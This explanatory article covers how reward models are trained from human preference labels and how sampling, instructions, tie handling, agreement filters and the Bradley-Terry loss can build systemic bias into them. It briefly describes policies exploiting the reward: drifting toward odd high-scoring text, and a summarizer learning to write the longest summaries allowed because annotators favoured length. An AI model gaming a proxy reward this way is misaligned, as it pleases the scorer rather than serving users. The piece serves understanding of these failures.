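# Training a reward model from human preference labels, and how systemic bias gets into it

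## What a reward model is and what bias in one means

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which is higher for answers that people are likely to prefer. Developers train it on preference labels. Annotators, who are usually paid, choose between two answers to the same prompt, and each label records one choice. The trained reward model then scores new answers in place of the annotators while developers train a language model, such as the one behind a chat assistant. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that earned a high reward.

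### Why a learned model gives the scores

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt. For some tasks a short program can supply it, by checking a sum or the result of a chess game, but most requests to an assistant have no such test. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot, and asks which is better. Unlike a question about the name of a president, this one has no answer key. Existing formulas for quality tend to be crude. Researchers long graded automatic summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. A summary can share many words with the human one and still get the main point wrong, and *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a 2020 paper by Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, treats ROUGE as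 only a rough proxy for quality.

People can judge a poem or a summary without a formula, but they can't judge as many as training requires. According to *learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's own account of its summarization project, the language model wrote a million summaries during training, and each needed a reward. At a minute per summary, the project's roughly 80 contractors would have needed more than five working weeks for a single training run, with the computers idle in the meantime. With a reward model, the contractors judge a limited sample, and the reward model extends their judgements to the rest.

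### One prompt, three stages

The recipe that became standard comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). They used it to build InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Suppose one of the prompts is a tenant's question: "My landlord has kept my deposit. What can I do?"

Training starts with a pretrained language model, a network that has learned to predict the next word of text from the web. Given the tenant's question, it may just continue with more questions like it, as a page from a housing forum would. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, annotators write good answers, and training adjusts the network until it produces similar ones. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this stage.

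The second stage produces the reward model. The fine-tuned model writes several answers to the tenant. One tells him to send a written demand and explains the small-claims court, while another offers little but sympathy. An annotator ranks them. To create the initial reward model, developers take an existing language model, usually the fine-tuned one, and change its last layer to output one number instead of a next word. They then train it on the annotators' choices until preferred answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. For InstructGPT, this stage used 33,000 prompts.

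In the third stage, developers train the language model itself, now called the policy, the usual reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. The policy writes a new answer to the tenant, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. No annotator sees any of this, and the 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for this stage had no human labels. Because the scores are imperfect, the policy could drift towards odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract from the reward a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's word probabilities move away from those of the model it started as. The penalty is named after Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. When OpenAI varied the strength of this penalty in the summary project, it found that pushing hard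 enough for a high score made the summaries worse.

The score in this pipeline predicts what the annotators would choose and does not measure whether an answer is right. Ouyang and colleagues describe the training target as the output "our labelers would prefer". Suppose one answer to the tenant gives the wrong legal deadline in confident, tidy prose, and another gives the right deadline clumsily. If an annotator who is not a lawyer picks the tidy answer, a reward model that scores it higher is working as trained. Lambert adds that the preferred answer is often just the best of those offered, and that sometimes every answer in a comparison is wrong.

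A reward model also depends on who made the choices it is trained on. Ouyang and colleagues state that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their roughly 40 contractors and the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions, and not to any broader notion of human values.

### From video clips to chat assistants

Researchers used the method on games and simulated robots before applying it to language. In earlier systems, people scored an agent's actions one by one, which takes too much human time when an agent needs thousands of hours of practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reduced that time by using a learned reward. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of agents playing Atari games or moving simulated robots, and picked the better clip, typically in three to five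 seconds. A network fitted to these choices then supplied the reward. The agents received human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the game or simulator, and the experiments with real people took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward by hand. The team chose comparisons over numerical scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some of the tasks, and they proved just as useful.

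OpenAI researchers applied the idea to text in 2019, and Stiennon and colleagues scaled it up a year later with summaries of Reddit posts. Their model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), trained on human feedback, beat one with 12 billion trained only to imitate human summaries. InstructGPT extended the approach to requests of all kinds. Annotators preferred the answers of its smallest version to those of GPT-3, a model over a hundred times larger. When OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, it said it had used the same methods with small changes in how it collected the data.

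### Human labels in 2026

At that time human labels were the only workable source of reward for open-ended requests, but developers now have several others. In AI feedback, a language model, instead of a human annotator, picks the better answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) presents this as a way to avoid the slowness of human annotation. Verifiable rewards come from a program that compares a mathematical result with the known solution or runs code to see if it works. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), verifiable rewards are reliable but need an outcome that a program can check, while preference-based reward models apply almost anywhere but need labels and can be opaque.

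An intermediate option is a rubric, a written list of criteria for one prompt. For the tenant, it might include "mentions a written demand" and "tells him to check the local deadline". A language model acts as judge, checking the response against each criterion, and its verdicts add up to a reward. Rubrics let developers use reinforcement learning on tasks with no single correct answer, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that the reward depends heavily on the quality of the judge.

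These sources mostly complement each other. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, cites work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions worked better than using either alone. The final training stage of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, also combined verifiable rewards with preference reward models. According to Lambert, preference training now mainly shapes style and the subtle qualities of an answer that are hard to quantify, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improves performance in fields such as mathematics.

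It is hard to say how much human labelling remains, because the leading companies do not publish their mix of human and AI labels. Lambert reports that they treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. He advises newcomers to start with AI feedback and expects larger projects to add human feedback later. These are an experienced practitioner's views rather than measurements, but they suggest that human labels are still used alongside AI feedback.

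Developers also use preference labels in less visible ways. Some train the policy on them directly, without a separate reward model, which is called direct preference optimisation. Others use them to build the rubric systems. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one network to write rubrics and another to judge by them, and rewards both when the resulting verdict matches a preference label. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) uses the labels less directly. A model writes rubrics and judges answers without access to the labels, which are then used only to select the examples whose scores agree with them. Bias in the labels would still influence which examples are kept. The same paper found that agreement with preference labels is distinct from usefulness in training a policy, and recommends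 evaluating the two separately.

### Noise, shift and systemic bias

InstructGPT's annotators clearly preferred its answers to GPT-3's, and it produced about 25% less toxic text when prompted to be respectful. But Ouyang and colleagues found no significant improvement on Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, two standard tests for social stereotypes, so a model can please its annotators more without being less biased. "Bias" has more than one meaning in this field, though. In everyday use, a biased judge is an unfair one. In statistics, a biased measurement misses in the same direction every time, whether or not anyone is harmed. People also use the word loosely for errors that are neither unfair nor systematic.

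A public-speaking contest shows the difference. A panel marks each speech out of ten, and some of the contestants speak a regional dialect.

Judges get tired, miss a joke or misread their own notes, so one speech that deserves a seven gets a five and another gets a nine. This is noise, and averaging reduces it. If a single mark is typically off by two points, the average of 100 independent marks is typically off by only 0.2, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of marks. Label noise in preference data behaves the same way. Christiano and colleagues allowed for it by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, even when one clip is obviously better. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, while two people choosing at random would agree on half. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness and some from honest differences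 of opinion. We cannot tell from the agreement rate alone how much comes from each, especially when only one person labels most comparisons, as happened with InstructGPT.

Now suppose the judges all prefer long speeches and add a point to any that runs over ten minutes, whoever gives it. A hundred more judges with the same preference would not remove the extra point. This is a consistent statistical shift, and one occurred in the summary project. OpenAI's annotators tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policy came to write the longest summaries allowed. After the researchers controlled for length, the rate at which people preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones fell from 70% to 65%. The shift accounted for less than half of the apparent gain, and it put no social group at a disadvantage.

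Finally, suppose the score sheet has a line for "correct pronunciation", which the organisers adopted years ago from a national contest. The judges apply it conscientiously, and every dialect speaker loses a point, even if no judge dislikes the dialect. This is systemic bias, which *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022; US National Institute of Standards and Technology Special Publication 1270) defines as resulting from the "procedures and practices of particular institutions" that favour some social groups and disadvantage or devalue others. It doesn't require conscious prejudice, only that the majority follow existing rules or norms. In preference labelling, the written instructions that tell annotators what a good answer looks like play much the same role as the score sheet.

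Deducting a point for dialect shifts scores consistently, as adding a point for length does. The two biases differ in whom they affect and where they come from, and both differences affect how one would find them. If one contestant in ten speaks the dialect, the deduction lowers the contest's average mark by only 0.1, which is easy to overlook unless someone compares the groups. The two can also overlap. If dialect speakers tended to give shorter speeches, they would earn the extra point for length less often, even if the scoring sheet had no rule about pronunciation.

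Schwartz and colleagues also list human bias as a separate category, meaning individuals' mental shortcuts, such as relying too heavily on the first piece of information they see. In a large pool of annotators, shortcuts that differ from person to person largely cancel out, like noise, but shared ones shift the labels in one direction.

These distinctions matter for Lambert's rule of thumb that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias" while AI feedback is the reverse. Lambert means "bias" in the statistical sense, and the rule is reasonable advice on how the two kinds of data behave in training, but it doesn't assure us that human labels are fair. If a panel of judges follows its score sheet closely, its marks will show little noise and a consistent deduction for dialect. A reward model trained on those marks will learn the deduction, and more marks from the same judges will only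 make it reproduce the deduction more exactly. Checking the model against new marks from those judges won't reveal the problem, because the new marks contain the same deduction.

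## Collecting the preference labels

Before an annotator chooses between two answers, the developer has decided which question to show, where the answers come from and what counts as a good answer. These decisions, along with the choice of annotators, can cause sampling skew, a mismatch between the people who give the labels and the people the language model will serve. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating preference labels as ground truth, like the labels in a mathematical dataset, because people give them under particular instructions, in a particular culture and under time pressure.

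### Prompts

Developers can take prompts from real users, write a fixed list, or let annotators ask whatever they like. For InstructGPT, OpenAI relied mainly on prompts that customers had typed into its Playground, a web page for trying out its models. The researchers removed near-duplicates and took no more than 200 prompts from any one customer. Prompts like these reflect real use, but only by existing customers. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this biased the group towards the company's own networks. Over 96% of the data was in English.

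Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, let the annotators write the prompts. They asked each annotator for six conversations with chatbots: two about anything, two about something that mattered to the annotator's values, and two about a subject that divides their community or country. Topics involving values or controversy bring out disagreements that everyday requests might not. But only one person judges each prompt, so if older and younger annotators give different ratings, the cause may be their tastes or the different things they asked about.

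*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's Community Alignment dataset, for which annotators wrote some of the prompts and Meta supplied others. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers. Shared prompts allow groups to be compared directly, but whoever writes those prompts also determines which disagreements can show up.

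### The answers on offer

The answers that annotators compare usually come from the model being trained. For InstructGPT, most came from fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, and some from versions already trained with reinforcement learning. This is a sensible default because the reward model will later score the same kind of text. But answers from one model tend to resemble each other, which limits what annotators can choose between.

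Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a chatbot that he is struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, a religious annotator can only choose the one she minds least, so recruiting more religious annotators wouldn't help.

To see how common this is, the team surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday prompts, participants chose among four answers, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values. They then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and placed people and models on two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from valuing economic and physical security ("survival") to valuing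 personal autonomy. People within each country spread widely over both scales, while the models' English answers clustered at the secular and autonomy ends and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

On average, a set of four answers sampled from one model in the usual way included a traditional one only 15% of the time. Making the model's choice of words more random did not reliably help. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%, and the figure for survival values rose from 30% to 53%. They then trained models on answers from each method to steer them towards particular values. Models trained on the usual answers beat the originals about as often as chance would predict, even when the answers came from 21 different models. Models trained on the deliberately varied answers won roughly 70–90% of the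 time. An AI judge both chose the preferred answers and graded the results, so the experiment shows what models can learn from a set of answers rather than how human annotators would label them.

Variety probably has a drawback, because labels on answers that the policy would rarely write are less informative about the ones it does write. Meta compromised by showing annotators three varied answers and one ordinary answer from its Llama model in the first turn of each conversation. Developers can also keep some features of the answers constant. Kirk and colleagues told their chatbots to stay within 50 words so that length would not influence the ratings as it had in OpenAI's summary project.

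The number of answers an annotator compares at once also matters. Comparing two at a time remains common because it is simple and, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes, fits naturally with statistical models of choice. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine answers, which produces more comparisons from each reading. A ranking of *K* answers contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers yield six comparisons and nine yield 36. But all 36 reflect one person's taste on one prompt, so a developer who counts them as 36 opinions will overestimate how many views the data contains. Community Alignment's annotators pick only the best of four answers, which gives three comparisons between the winner and each loser but leaves the order of the losers unknown.

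### One standard or each annotator's own view

Instructions can ask annotators to apply a rule or to give their own opinion. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2022) calls the first approach prescriptive and the second descriptive, and argues that developers should choose one openly. A company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying how opinions differ needs descriptive ones.

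An experiment on labelling hate speech shows how much the wording of instructions matters. Sixty annotators, divided at random into three groups of 20, judged whether the same 200 Twitter posts were hateful. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?", and pairs of its members agreed on 74% of posts on average. The second group had to apply detailed criteria and agreed on 94%. The third group received the same question as the second but only a short definition of hate speech, and agreed on 73%. Without detailed guidance, the third group seems to have fallen back on personal views, even though the question asked them to apply criteria. The annotators made yes-or-no judgements about single posts, so the percentages may not carry over to comparisons between chatbot answers. But the result suggests that a developer who asks annotators to "choose the more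 helpful answer", and adds only a sentence defining "helpful", may be collecting personal opinions without meaning to.

Prescriptive instructions make mistakes easier to find, because a disagreement means somebody misread the rules or the rules are unclear. They also put the standard in writing, so others can object to it. But someone has to choose that standard, and Röttger and colleagues warn that the process can disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in it. The 94% agreement is not evidence that the criteria were fair.

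Descriptive instructions keep differences of opinion in the data, but these are hard to tell from carelessness. They also require many more annotators. According to Röttger and colleagues, a representative picture of opinion on a single item takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators, and a developer who then reduces the votes to one majority label discards the differences of opinion that the method was meant to collect.

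InstructGPT's labelling instructions were mostly prescriptive. They defined helpful, truthful and harmless answers with examples, such as not assuming that "football" means the American game, but left hard trade-offs to the annotators' judgement. Annotators prioritised helpfulness when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, so the reward model learned different priorities from those used to judge the finished model. The researchers also told annotators to reward humility about uncertain claims, which they suspect is partly why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions. PRISM took a descriptive approach and gave its participants no guidelines on what makes a good response.

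### Ties and strength of preference

When an annotator sees no real difference between two answers, forcing a choice adds noise to the labels. Allowing ties avoids that, but the developer then has to decide what to do with them. OpenAI encouraged InstructGPT's annotators to record ties and dropped them before training the reward model.

Dropping ties can cause sampling skew even when the annotators are representative. Suppose that 50 homeowners find two answers to the tenant equally good, while 50 renters prefer the one that names the small-claims court. Dropping the ties leaves only the renters' labels, so the data shows a unanimous preference that half the annotators didn't have. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) finds that a model that doesn't account for ties gives a biased measure of how strong preferences are. Its experiments used no real human labels with ties, because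 such data is expensive to collect. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, reports that standard training often gives the two items in a tied pair clearly different scores, and that a method designed for ties keeps the scores close.

Choosing between answers also doesn't record how strongly the annotator prefers one. PRISM's participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100 without showing it to them. Kirk and colleagues point out that ratings can be turned into rankings afterwards, but not the reverse. However, sliders take more thought, which adds noise, and people use them differently. One participant may rate a good answer 95 and a poor one 10, while another with the same opinion gives 65 and 50. If the developer treats these numbers as a common scale, people who give extreme ratings have more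 influence on the reward model, and so do groups in which such ratings are more common.

### Who gives the labels

The commercial workforce that labelled data for InstructGPT is unusually well documented, though the example is now historical. OpenAI found its 40 or so contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It wanted people sensitive to the preferences of different groups, but for legal reasons it could not hire by demographic criteria, so it used a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own, aiming for about 75% agreement on each task. They also graded the candidates' own replies to delicate prompts, and asked which topics or cultural groups the candidates felt able to judge.

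Only 19 of the contractors answered a voluntary demographic survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, or three or four people each. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree. These figures describe the workforce only roughly, but they clearly don't match the general population of any country.

The annotators who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 73% of the time. A second group, which produced no training data, agreed 77% of the time, although OpenAI had not given its members the screening test. This group also preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the first. That is good evidence that the model had not just learned the quirks of its 40 annotators, but weaker evidence about the wider public, because both groups came from the same two suppliers.

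Kirk and colleagues designed PRISM around the question of who should give feedback. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through the research platform Prolific in late 2023, and paid them £9 an hour. In the United Kingdom and the United States, they matched the samples to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate national studies with quotas, so that the countries with the most Prolific workers would not dominate the sample. Every participant filled in a survey about their background and values before talking to the chatbots, so each rating can be linked to a detailed profile. The sample still leans towards white, Western and educated people, and everyone in it speaks English.

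Community Alignment is larger and less dependent on English. Its 3,603 annotators come from the same five countries as Meta's survey but are different people, hired through a labelling platform at $28 to $90 an hour. Meta also built a subset for each country, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Zhang and colleagues avoid calling these subsets representative because they did not match them on education or region, which they had done for the survey.

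| | InstructGPT | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | about 40 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Source of prompts | mainly customers | participants | Meta and annotators |
| Task | rank 4 to 9 answers | rate up to 4 answers, then 2 per turn | choose the best of 4 |
| People per prompt | usually 1 | 1 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Share in English | over 96% | 99% | 34% |

*PLURAL* (2026), a newer multi-country dataset, criticises PRISM for its tilt towards Western countries and for samples too small to train a country-specific version of a model. Community Alignment has more data than PLURAL for India and Brazil, even counting only the prompts that annotators wrote themselves.

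A small team of annotators is easier to train and supervise than a broad sample. Ouyang and colleagues kept theirs small so that they could train the annotators closely and answer their questions in a shared chat room. But a narrow pool can bias the reward model. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) suggests the uneven geographic distribution of labelling work as one possible reason why reward models agree with some groups more than others.

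### Checking the labels

Some annotators click through without reading. To find them, developers commonly measure how often each annotator agrees with the others or with an expert, and remove those who score low. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes both checks as standard. Some developers also filter individual labels by agreement. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset with over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, the researchers collected three to five labels for each pair of answers and kept the three that agreed most. They discarded the pair if even those three were far apart. If five annotators split three against two, this method removes the two minority labels, and the remaining record looks unanimous.

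Filtering annotators by how often they agree with each other can remove people with minority preferences as if they were careless. Suppose that, on prompts about grief, 80 of 100 annotators prefer secular answers and 20 prefer religious ones, and everyone picks the kind they prefer 90% of the time. Two members of the same group then agree on 82% of comparisons, and members of different groups agree on 18%. On average, a majority member agrees with each other annotator about 69% of the time, a minority member about 30%, and someone who clicks at random 50%. A filter that removes the annotators with the lowest agreement would therefore remove all 20 who prefer religious answers before it removed someone clicking at random.

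The outcome changes if only a tenth of the prompts are about grief and everyone shares the same preferences on the rest. The averages are then about 81% for the majority, 77% for the minority and 50% for the random clicker. A cautious filter now removes only the random clicker, but a stricter one also starts to remove the minority.

Real data shows a similar pattern. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common filters on two datasets in which the careless annotators were already known. One had 123 people rating the safety of chatbot conversations, 19 of them careless, and the other had 207 crowd workers answering a survey, 40 of them careless. Removing a few people did little harm, but once the filters removed more than about 5%, the average label moved away from the genuine annotators' average. On the survey data, no filter classified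 people more accurately than keeping everyone. Most careless annotators looked statistically like everybody else, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer instead of choosing at random. Someone who always gives the most popular answer will score well on agreement, so filters based on disagreement can miss them. Two datasets are a narrow base, but Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 and only these two met their requirements, partly because researchers often lose the labels they reject.

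Attention checks and the time spent on each task are better signs of carelessness than unpopular opinions, because they don't depend on what the annotator prefers. Meta trained all its annotators, tested their attention and had people review their written reasons for their choices. Researchers can also use statistical methods to check whether disagreement correlates with group membership. One of these, *NUTMEG* (2025), recovered the views of both a majority and a minority in simulations, even though the minority supplied only a quarter as much data. It became less accurate for the minority as careless labels increased, and it works poorly when too few minority annotators see the same item.

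### Could stress shift the labels?

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that working conditions may change annotators' preferences. Its hypothesis is that annotators under prolonged strain, for instance from reading about abuse or self-harm, come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation over answers that move on to practical advice. If 20% of labels came from annotators in this state, and the strain made them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, the overall preference for comforting answers would rise by three percentage points (0.20 × 0.15). Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove this shift. Annotators at one supplier often share schedules and material, so their labels might shift together, and checking whether they agree would then not reveal the bias.

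These numbers are illustrations, and nobody has yet tested the hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk state that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, where workers review violent or abusive material, and that there is little direct evidence from preference labelling. Their planned pilot would examine the emotional tone of three versions of an open model. It could show whether their measures work, but it couldn't show that stressed annotators caused a comforting tone, since a company may have wanted a warm chatbot. A proper test would follow the same annotators over time and check whether their choices shift as they see more distressing material. If the labels stayed stable once the researchers had accounted for changes in topic, model and instructions, the hypothesis would lose support.

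### Records to keep

Such a test needs records that many projects don't keep or publish. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to examine 2,667 annotation tasks in research papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025. The papers reported how annotators were recruited for 90% of tasks, but reported their language proficiency for only 24% and any training for only 19%. They made guidelines available for 34%. A project may have taken steps that its paper doesn't report, but outsiders can't check.

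The most important record for a later audit of bias is each individual vote, including ties and votes that a filter rejected, because individual votes cannot be recovered from a majority label. Each vote needs a pseudonymous annotator identifier so that an auditor can tell a hundred people who share a view from one person who labelled a hundred pairs. With timestamps, an auditor can look for fatigue, rushed work and changes after the instructions were revised, provided that the developer keeps every version of the instructions. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) recommends also recording which guideline each label relied on. Written reasons, such as those in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), help an auditor see what annotators were responding to.

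Demographic details allow comparisons between groups, but they are sensitive. Kunilovskaya and colleagues caution against collecting them when unnecessary or unsafe. PRISM obtained informed consent, offered "Prefer not to say" for every standard demographic question, and let people describe their ethnicity and religion in their own words. Developers have to ask these questions while the annotators are still working, because it may be impossible to reach them after the contract ends.

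## Fitting the reward model

A reward model begins as a language model with its last layer replaced. The language model processes text in tokens (words or parts of words) and, for each token, computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that summarises the text so far. The original last layer turned that list into a score for every possible next token. The replacement, a much smaller layer called the reward head, multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds up the results to get the reward.

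The head uses only the final token's hidden state, because a language model works from left to right and has processed the whole prompt and answer only at the end. The head's weights start random, so its first scores are meaningless. Training usually adjusts both the head and the language model beneath it, as in *CRISP* (2026), a project on cultural norms that started from models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Training only the head takes less compute, but the head can then use only distinctions that the language model already makes. *OR Else* (2026) trained a two-layer head of about a million parameters on an unchanged one-billion-parameter model.

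### From scores to choices

Annotators choose between answers and never see a score, so developers need an assumption that links the two. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the model assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*(A)) / [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))]

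Dividing the top and bottom by exp(*r*(A)) gives a simpler form:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))] = sigmoid(*r*(A) − *r*(B))

The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The probability of preferring A depends only on the reward gap, *r*(A) − *r*(B). A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Statisticians have long used this formula to rank sports teams from match results. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out that reward modelling has far fewer comparisons per item. On a public leaderboard of 130 chatbots, each chatbot took part in over 26,000 comparisons on average, which is plenty to estimate its strength. An answer in a preference dataset typically appears in only one comparison, and the policy will later write answers that nobody has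 compared. The reward model can still score these answers because it computes the score from the text. If annotators prefer answers that name a deadline in some pairs, the network can give credit for deadlines in other answers. It would apply a penalty for dialect to new answers in the same way.

### The loss and its gradient

Training looks for the network weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns it into a quantity to minimise. Each pair then contributes

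loss = −log sigmoid(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected))

where log is the natural logarithm. This is the negative log-likelihood. It equals 0.69 when the two scores are the same, approaches zero as the chosen answer pulls ahead, and grows without limit as it falls behind.

Suppose the reward model scores the answer that tells the tenant about the small-claims court at 1.2 and the sympathetic one at 0.7. The gap is 0.5, so the model predicts that annotators will choose the first answer 62% of the time. The loss is −log 0.62, or 0.47, if the annotator chooses the first answer, and −log 0.38, or 0.97, if the annotator chooses the sympathetic one.

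The gradient, the slope of the loss, determines how far and in which direction training moves the scores. For a single pair, its size is 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. In the example, a label for the first answer produces a gradient of size 0.38, which widens the gap between the scores, and a label for the second produces one of size 0.62, which narrows it. Training then passes the gradient back through the network and changes each weight a little.

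*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) compares the way the loss weights pairs to hard-example mining, which concentrates training on difficult cases. When the model ranks a pair correctly with a score gap of 3, the gradient with respect to that gap has a magnitude of only 0.05. If the label contradicts the model's ranking, the magnitude is 0.95. Such a label may be a slip or may come from someone whose tastes differ from the majority's, and the gradient is the same in either case.

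### When annotators disagree

Suppose 70% of annotators prefer answer A and 30% prefer B. At a gap of 0.5, the labels for A widen the gap with an average force of 0.7 × 0.38, or 0.26, and the labels for B narrow it with a force of 0.3 × 0.62, or 0.19. The gap therefore grows until the two forces balance. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, write the average loss, for a share *p* who prefer A, as

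−*p* × log sigmoid(gap) − (1 − *p*) × log sigmoid(−gap)

The slope of the average loss is sigmoid(gap) − *p*, which is zero when the predicted probability equals the share *p*. The best-fitting gap is therefore ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). For a share of 70%, this is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Even at that gap, the average loss is 0.61, not far below the 0.69 of a model that gives both answers the same score. A loss that stays high may therefore reflect disagreement among people rather than a poor model.

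The loss is lowest at a reward gap of 4.6 when 99% of labels favor one response, and at 6.9 when 99.9% do. When the labels are unanimous, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so there is no best gap. Most datasets have only one label per pair, and a single label is always unanimous. Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating the share for one pair to within ten percentage points would take 28 to 97 labels when the true share is between 30% and 70%, depending on the level of confidence required. In practice the network estimates the share from many similar pairs, each with its own label. This works less well for unusual prompts, where one annotator's choice may be the only evidence.

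### Why the scores have no zero

If the reward model added 10 to the score of every answer to the tenant's question, the gaps between scores would stay the same, and so would the predicted probabilities and the loss. The labels therefore cannot determine where zero lies. The added constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because annotators normally compare only answers to the same prompt. If an answer to the tenant scores 3 and a poem about a goldfish scores 1, the answer is not necessarily better of its kind than the poem.

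Raw scores from two reward models are not comparable either, because different models use very different ranges of scores. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) converted each model's scores into ranks before comparing them to see whether reward models favour text from the language models they started from. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) reports differences in reward for the same reason. Anyone checking a reward model for bias should likewise compare answers to the same prompt, instead of average scores for prompts from different groups.

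The size of the gap between two scores is meaningful, unlike the zero point. Doubling every score keeps the ranking the same but widens a gap of 0.5 to 1, which raises the predicted probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred from 62% to 73%.

### A documented recipe

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, describes one reward model in full. The team trained it on 82,000 pairs, some from public human-labelled data and some they built themselves. One public dataset had 40,000 pairs, and the team dropped the roughly 4,000 in which annotators had rated the two answers about equal. In the pairs the team built, the good answer came from a weaker language model and the bad one from a stronger model given a slightly off-topic version of the prompt. If the stronger model had always written the good answer, the two answers would have been too easy to tell apart.

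The starting model was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open Chinese chat model with 72 billion parameters. Training made one pass over the data in batches of 256 pairs, or about 320 updates. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 2 × 10⁻⁶.

**Starting model and size.** NVIDIA's team tried four sizes of the same model. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models score the better of two answers higher, the score rose from 92.0% with 7 billion parameters to 95.2% with 72 billion. The smaller models also weighted an answer's style more heavily than its overall quality. A small reward model takes less compute to run on millions of answers, but this finding suggests it relies more on proxy features, properties that are common in preferred answers but don't make them better.

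A reward model's performance depends on which model it starts from, as well as on size. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models of up to 10 billion parameters. Replacing Meta's Llama 3, which many developers use by default, with the best model of similar size improved results by 3% to 14%. Previous training matters too. A reward model built on a raw pretrained Llama scored 72.9 on RewardBench, while one built on a version with supervised fine-tuning scored 84.2. Ahrabian and colleagues found that further preference training of the starting model lowered the score by 3–5%, but Malik and colleagues found no overall loss when they used the same family of models and a different test.

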